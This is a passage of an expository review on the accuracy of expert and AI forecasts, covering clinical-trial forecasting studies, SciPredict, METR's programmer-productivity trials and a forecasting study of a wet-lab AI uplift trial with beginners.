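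More than a fifth of the investigators gave their treatment at least a 90% chance of a significant result. Benjamin and colleagues point out that such confidence is rarely justified if a trial has 80% statistical power. In such a trial, an investigator who is 60% sure that the treatment works as well as planned should forecast about 48% (60% of 80%), plus a little for significant results that arise by chance.

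These figures may not reflect what the investigators privately believed. The survey took about five minutes and offered no reward for accuracy, and some investigators may have wanted to sound confident. Only 16.7% of those invited took part. But developers on a panel that judges their own product have the same reasons to sound confident, so the results are still a useful warning about such panels.

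The investigators were too optimistic overall, but their AUC of 0.76 for the main result shows that they tended to give higher forecasts to the trials that succeeded. If every investigator had lowered the forecast by the average excess of 16.3 points, the Brier score would have fallen by 0.163², from 0.25 to about 0.22. Subtracting the average excess from the recruitment and timing forecasts would improve their scores from 0.38 to about 0.25 and from 0.52 to about 0.17, respectively. Nobody could have known the exact corrections beforehand, but an organiser with a record of earlier forecasts could estimate them.

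A panel can therefore use developers' knowledge without accepting their numbers uncritically. A developer who overestimates the chance of success by 16 points raises the average of a four-person panel by 4 points. An overestimate of 59 points for the chance that the product will be ready on time raises the average by about 15. A better method is to record the developer's forecast separately and start from how often similar projects succeeded. Developers may still be able to identify the most promising of several versions.

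However, excluding the developers doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020), Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues asked 71 neurology experts to forecast the results of three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The experts who were co-investigators on the trials were about as accurate as the independent experts.

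The neurologists had to predict how patients in the treatment and placebo groups would fare, so Atanasov and colleagues used a version of the Brier score for several ordered outcomes. Its values are not comparable with scores for yes-or-no forecasts. They used a noncommittal forecast as the benchmark. For the stroke trial, the pooled forecast scored 0.340, much worse than the benchmark's 0.185. The pooled forecasts for multiple sclerosis (0.107 against 0.098) and ALS (0.090 for both) roughly matched the benchmark. Only 18% of the experts beat the benchmark individually, and only 44% gave 95% ranges that contained the actual results.

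Three trials are too few to show how well neurologists forecast in general.

### Natural science and AI forecasters

Experts also have trouble predicting experiments that don't involve patients' behaviour. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) took 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology studies that appeared after March 2025. Experts matched to their subfields read a description of each experiment and predicted its outcome, either by choosing from three or four possible answers or by giving an explanation or a number. They answered about 20% of the questions correctly, ranging from 9% in chemistry to 26% in physics.

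This is a low score, but the test was hard. The experts had to predict specific findings, not just whether an intervention would help. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, so someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score at most about 13%.

The experts were much better at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Each expert rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. Accuracy was about 5% on questions with the lowest rating and about 80% on those with the highest. Overall accuracy was only about 20%, so if accuracy was at least 5% at every other level, at most about a fifth of the answers had the highest rating.

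An organiser could put the same question to a panel before asking for forecasts. If most members say that only an experiment can settle the matter, their forecasts deserve little weight. DellaVigna and Vivalt's results are a reason not to trust the most confident person, but the feasibility ratings compare questions rather than people. An expert may know which questions are hard without knowing who on the panel is best at answering them.

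Sehwag and colleagues gave the same questions to 15 AI models, which answered between 14% and 26% correctly. The models were much worse than the experts at judging when their own answers were reliable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% regardless of how confident they were or how feasible they considered the question. The highest score on Scale AI's public leaderboard, *SciPredict*, is 25.3%, for a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. The leaderboard lists no models from 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how the much stronger models available late that year would perform.

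Models did better in narrower tests. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, which tests whether models and neuroscientists can predict findings in the field. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, the models were right 81.4% of the time and the 171 human experts 63.4%. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of which of two AI research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. The paper's system, a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training and a tool for finding papers, was right 64.4% of the time in research on language processing and clearly beat a group of human experts. It did almost as well (63.6%) on unpublished ideas, which it could not have looked up.

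*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reported that smaller models trained to compare research ideas matched or beat frontier models at forecasting which ideas would succeed. The training data came only from language-processing benchmarks, so the method may not carry over to medicine or to trials with users.

The format of the questions explains part of the gap between these scores and SciPredict's. A person who guesses between two ideas is right half the time. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the answer options from their multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy fell. A company will probably get a better answer if it asks a panel which of two designs will help patients more, instead of asking by how many percentage points each will help.

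### Familiar patterns and feedback

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer one explanation for why economists could forecast key-pressing when neurologists couldn't forecast a stroke trial. They argue that experts develop sound intuition only if their environment is predictable and they have the chance to learn its regularities. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns, for instance, could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. They saw many babies and soon found out which ones were ill. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

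The results fit the part about predictability fairly well. People usually work harder for more money, and forecasters in the key-pressing experiment had three results that showed how much harder. Each condition also had about 550 workers, so luck had little influence on the averages. A medical trial is harder to predict because its result depends partly on chance. Suppose half of all treatments work, and trials succeed for 80% of the treatments that work and 2.5% of those that don't. Even someone who knew which treatments worked would have an average Brier score of about 0.09, where zero is perfect. Experts in SciPredict also did far better on outcomes they considered predictable.

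The evidence on feedback is weaker. Academics with longer careers or publications on the topic were no better at forecasting, though they should have been if academics learned to forecast by seeing the results of experiments. Online workers with no training in economics ranked the conditions as well as the academics did. The forecasters may all have relied on an everyday understanding of what motivates people. Economists read many results but rarely write down a forecast first, so they may not notice when they would have been wrong.

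Doussau and colleagues tested feedback directly and found no benefit, but their training covered only five completed trials, which is very little compared with a nurse's years on a ward. Their result is evidence against a quick training session but leaves open whether hundreds of graded forecasts could help.

This explanation fits the lead investigators less well. They learn unambiguously whether a trial recruited enough patients and finished on time, and delays are so common that a simple rule can predict them. Yet their forecasts of recruitment and timing were their worst. Trials take years, so each investigator may have had only a few to learn from. But they could have looked up how other trials had fared, and most seem not to have used that information. Kahneman had a similar experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training.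 The training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure about each new candidate.

So experts need a reason to use the feedback they get. If the company with the hospital app uses trials of other patient leaflets as calibration questions, it could show the panel the answers before asking about the app. This would give the members a base rate and make it harder to ignore, though it might not make them more skilled.

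### Are the tests too hard?

One objection to all the medical studies is that they test experts on cases where experts are bound to do badly. Under the principle of clinical equipoise, doctors should not start a randomised trial unless the expert community is uncertain whether the new treatment is better than the usual one. Kimmelman told The ASCO Post that there would be no point in running the trials if their results were completely predictable. Obviously useless or obviously excellent treatments rarely reach a randomised trial, so the studies don't measure how well experts recognise them.

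Experts can look much less accurate when researchers test only the treatments whose results are hard to predict. Suppose there are 100 possible treatments. Experts expect 30 of them to work, and 95% of those do. They expect another 30 to fail, and only 5% of those work. They can't predict the remaining 40, half of which work. An expert who forecasts 95%, 5% and 50% for the three groups has a Brier score of 0.13 and an AUC of 0.88 over all 100 treatments. If researchers run trials only on the 40 uncertain ones, the same expert scores 0.25 and 0.5, the same as someone who knows nothing about the treatments and forecasts 50% for each.

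The objection explains the first group of oncologists' poor discrimination well, but it doesn't excuse their individual Brier score of 0.29. Equipoise allows individual doctors to hold strong opinions as long as the community is undecided, and the oncologists seem to have done so. But an expert who knows that equally competent colleagues disagree should forecast closer to 50%, or to the base rate, and would then score about 0.25 or better. Selection doesn't explain the investigators' forecasts of recruitment and timing either, since nobody chooses trials because it is unclear whether they will finish on time.

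The second group of cancer specialists also shows that selection doesn't remove every difference between trials. Some treatments enter trials with much better evidence than others. Kimmelman noted that companies surprisingly often start a large final-stage trial without supporting evidence from a smaller one, and experts may be able to spot some of these weak candidates.

The objection matters more to a developer early in a project. A company with 20 rough ideas for helping patients take their medicines still has to discard the hopeless ones, and a panel may be much better at that than the trial forecasts suggest. Once the company has one promising app and is deciding whether to pay for a trial, it has already made the easy decisions, and its question is much like the ones on which the oncologists and neurologists did badly.

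## Panels that predict how much AI will help people

In two trials from 2025, researchers asked experts to forecast uplift, the improvement people get from using AI, before anyone knew the results. One trial tested experienced programmers and the other beginners in a biology laboratory. The typical expert greatly overestimated uplift in both trials.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models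 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in their skill had little effect on the comparison.

Before each coin flip, the programmers estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. The researchers also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to forecast the result. The table shows the answers as minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

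| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The experts thought AI would save almost 40% of the time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The programmers' estimates were closer, but they also thought AI saved time, even after many hours of using the tools. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged AI's effect. The researchers offered the experts up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the experts' error.

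The measurement is imprecise because the trial had only 16 programmers. In a later update, METR (2026) gives a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer with AI, so the slowdown may have been trivial. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, which the researchers adjusted to 19% because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 24% saving the programmers forecast, and METR (2025) considers the evidence for this gap stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The programmers timed their own work, which is a weakness, but since they believed AI was helping, wishful reporting would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

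Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their code so well that AI could add little. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers said AI did worse in projects that large. AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Its output was unreliable, so the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and correcting them. The fifth cause was the programmers' optimism about AI. It was optional on every task, so programmers who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it. Some said AI made the work less tiring, which would be a good reason to accept a slower pace, but the evidence that this mattered was unclear. The researchers consider all these explanations speculative because the trial was too small to test them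 separately.

### Programmers with newer tools

The slowdown in METR's first trial does not show how the tools of late 2026 affect programmers' speed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In that trial, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

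METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If a programmer has two tasks like that and eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but the trial measures no effect if the programmer submits only the eight.

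Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on the kind of belief that the first trial found to be wrong. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate chart. A programmer who uses AI to finish a 20-hour task in 2 hours gains less than 18 hours' worth of value if the task was never worth 20 hours.

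The respondents also put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial, under way that month, measured a slowdown. The respondents may still have been right, since they were different people from the trial's participants and did different work. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR examined seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It could see the finished work in only two of those cases, and concluded that both people had overstated the gain.

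Records of people's work with AI also suggest large time savings. METR (2026) analysed such records for seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose to use AI on the tasks where it helps most.

The newest experiment gives everyone the same task, so participants cannot hold back tasks that suit AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone used AI, the pilot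 does not show how either group would have done without it.

Other evidence from late 2026 also suggests that AI is now a real help to programmers and researchers. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are analysed. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the most informative evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

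A gain for individual programmers may not reliably predict the gain for their employer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but output rose less. When programmers used AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for changes more often. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also describes a large increase in code without a matching increase in new software. An expert who correctly forecast the effect on coding could therefore overestimate the effect on finished products.

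### Beginners in a laboratory

The second trial with recorded forecasts was Active Site's, in which 153 beginners worked in a laboratory with or without mid-2025 AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

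| Median forecast | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, the virologists were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists know the work best, but they may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

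This ranking of the groups is uncertain. The difference between the virologists and everyone else was not statistically significant (P = 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without), and the evidence for a difference between superforecasters and the two expert groups combined was even weaker. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the answers, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the draws. The ranking also depends on what is being predicted. The virologists were badly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but they predicted the smallest relative benefit from AI, which was closest to the truth. A developer who asks a panel only for the success rate with the product can't distinguish errors about beginners' success from errors about AI's relative benefit.

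The trial's planners were even more optimistic than the typical forecaster. From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that 75 people per group would give 90% power. The actual success rate without AI was 6.6%. With that baseline and about 76 people per group, the usual formula gives 80% power only if AI raises the success rate to about 22%, more than three times the baseline. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is slightly more sensitive because it can detect only a benefit, but they still estimated just 36% power if AI doubled the odds of success.

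The other measurements were more favourable to AI. On the core task that most people finished, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and the AI group took about six days less. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the figure as 16 of 17.

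A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because people had to complete the early steps of a task before the later ones. A group that started better would probably stay ahead on most later steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably helped these beginners a little, but the trial doesn't rule out that they made no difference.

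### What recorded forecasts add to a trial

Forecasts recorded before a trial show which beliefs its result contradicts, so readers can learn from the trial even if it finds no significant effect. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded. If one expert had forecast a 27% success rate and another 7%, that result would be about 200,000 times as likely if the second expert was right. But it would be less than twice as likely at a true rate of 7% as at 9%. The trial therefore gives overwhelming evidence against the typical forecast and almost none about whether AI had a small effect.

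A written forecast also prevents people from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result. Righetti, in his essay for METR, calls the recorded predictions a very useful reference point. He also says experts had disagreed strongly about how well beginners would do without AI, so the control group's result was informative in itself. If a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, experts will have a baseline for judging how much that matters.

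The forecasters also estimated how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They counted an outbreak as major if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

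This is a small change after such a large surprise. It could be reasonable, because an outbreak depends on much more than whether beginners can do laboratory work. But the forecasters' answers to another question suggest that many had not considered the trial result they expected when they first estimated the risk. Asked about a repeat trial with newer models, they gave a median risk of 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Their original estimate was also 0.3%, even though they then expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. Medians for different questions need not fit together exactly, but a forecaster who used the expected trial result to estimate the risk would have started with a higher estimate and lowered it more.

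The forecasters' estimates of the risk were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues read this as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the group, as members of Delphi panels do.

Developers can also benefit from asking for estimates under several possible results. Before a trial of the hospital app, the company could ask its panel what to do if the gain is 0, 3 or 10 points. If the panel recommends releasing the app in every case, the trial won't change the decision. If its advice depends on the result, the members have committed to an interpretation before they know which result they will have to explain.

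### Too much expected of users, too little of models

Forecasts of what AI models can do by themselves, by contrast, have tended to be too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated the results most, but AI experts underestimated them too. Todd himself had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Parry and colleagues also note that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

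The superforecasters were the most accurate on the laboratory trial but among the least accurate on AI capabilities. A habit of forecasting low would explain both results. One trial with a low result can't show whether they understood beginners better than the virologists did or were just more cautious.

The contrast is partly one of timing. Both 2025 trials tested existing models, while Todd's forecasts concerned future ones. A panel that looks ahead can make both mistakes at once. For example, it might expect the hospital app to help 10 patients in 100 now and 12 in two years, when the true figures are 3 and 12 because the model behind the app improves quickly. The second forecast is right only because the panel's two errors cancel out, so its accuracy would be a poor reason to trust the panel's next forecast.

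After learning the results, the forecasters expected that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the Active Site trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They may have corrected the first error but repeated the second. Models improved a great deal between mid-2025 and late 2026, and in METR's pilot a newer model made a large difference to its users.

### Does a model's skill predict its usefulness?

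Experts may overestimate uplift because they see how skilled a model is and assume its users will gain most of that skill. Models had outscored virologists on test questions shortly before the Active Site trial, so a forecaster who knew this had some reason to expect a large benefit.

This assumption works much better for some tasks than others. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of four sets of problems they beat experts who had no AI. On such problems, a correct answer from the model is most of what the user needs. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when it is wrong. In the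 British trial of medical assistants, much of the models' knowledge did not make it into users' answers. The same was true to some extent even in the computer study, where the models working alone often beat the beginners who used them.

So a model's skill is a reasonable guide to its usefulness when users can hand in its output almost unchanged. But misplaced faith in that skill doesn't explain all the forecasting errors. The typical forecaster of the Active Site trial expected 12% of the group without AI to succeed, almost twice the actual share, an error that has nothing to do with AI. Forecasters were also too optimistic in DellaVigna and Vivalt's projects, so some of the overestimate may be ordinary optimism about anything new. In METR's trial, the machine-learning experts, who presumably knew the most about what the models could do, gave almost the same forecast as the economists.

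The experts in METR's trial may also have relied on earlier experiments. Becker and colleagues cite two in which AI cut the time for programming tasks by 56% and 21%. These average 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups forecast. That may be a coincidence, but an expert who started from published results, as good forecasting practice recommends, would have reached a similar figure. Both experiments used artificial tasks. In the one that found a 56% saving, programmers wrote a very simple web server from scratch, and AI models had probably seen many similar programs in training. A base rate helps only if the past cases resemble the new one, and METR's trial was very different because its programmers had maintained the same huge project for years.

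The programmers' mistake needs another explanation, because they could judge from their own work and still believed after the trial that AI had saved them time. The beginners in the laboratory were more realistic. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Perhaps failure is easier to notice in a laboratory, where an experiment visibly doesn't work, than in programming, where a task gets done either way and only the time differs.

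A better test of the explanation would be to split experts at random into two groups, describe a planned trial to both, and tell only one group how well the model scores on benchmarks. If that group forecasts a much larger benefit, the scores are influencing its forecasts. If both groups overestimate the benefit by the same amount, something else is causing the error.

### Do trials underestimate practised users?

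The forecasts may have been reasonable and the trials too pessimistic. Righetti raises this possibility about the trial he helped to lead, which measured both what a model could do and how well people used it. Many beginners may be slow to learn. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Other companies may also need months to build tools that make a new model easier to use.

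The evidence from the trials gives this reply only limited support. Participants in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using AI. Those who then used it more were not significantly more successful on the one task with enough completions to check. The estimate is too imprecise to settle this, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. In METR's first trial, only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. The researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

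METR's second trial supports the reply more strongly. The people who refused to work without AI were probably those who had learned to get the most from it, so their absence made AI look less useful than it was. The returning programmers also did much better than in the first trial, but the tools had changed too, so the improvement can't be attributed to practice alone. The November 2026 pilot separates the effects of practice and tools more cleanly. Participants were randomly assigned a model, so experience should have been similar in both groups, and the advantage of Fable 5 probably came from the model.

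Even if trials do underestimate how much AI helps practised users, that doesn't excuse the experts' errors. METR told its experts how many of the programmers had used AI tools before, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about beginners. The experts had to predict how these people would do, including how well they would learn to use AI in the time they had. A company that expects its users to improve with practice should ask its panel for separate forecasts for the first and sixth months, then measure the results in both.
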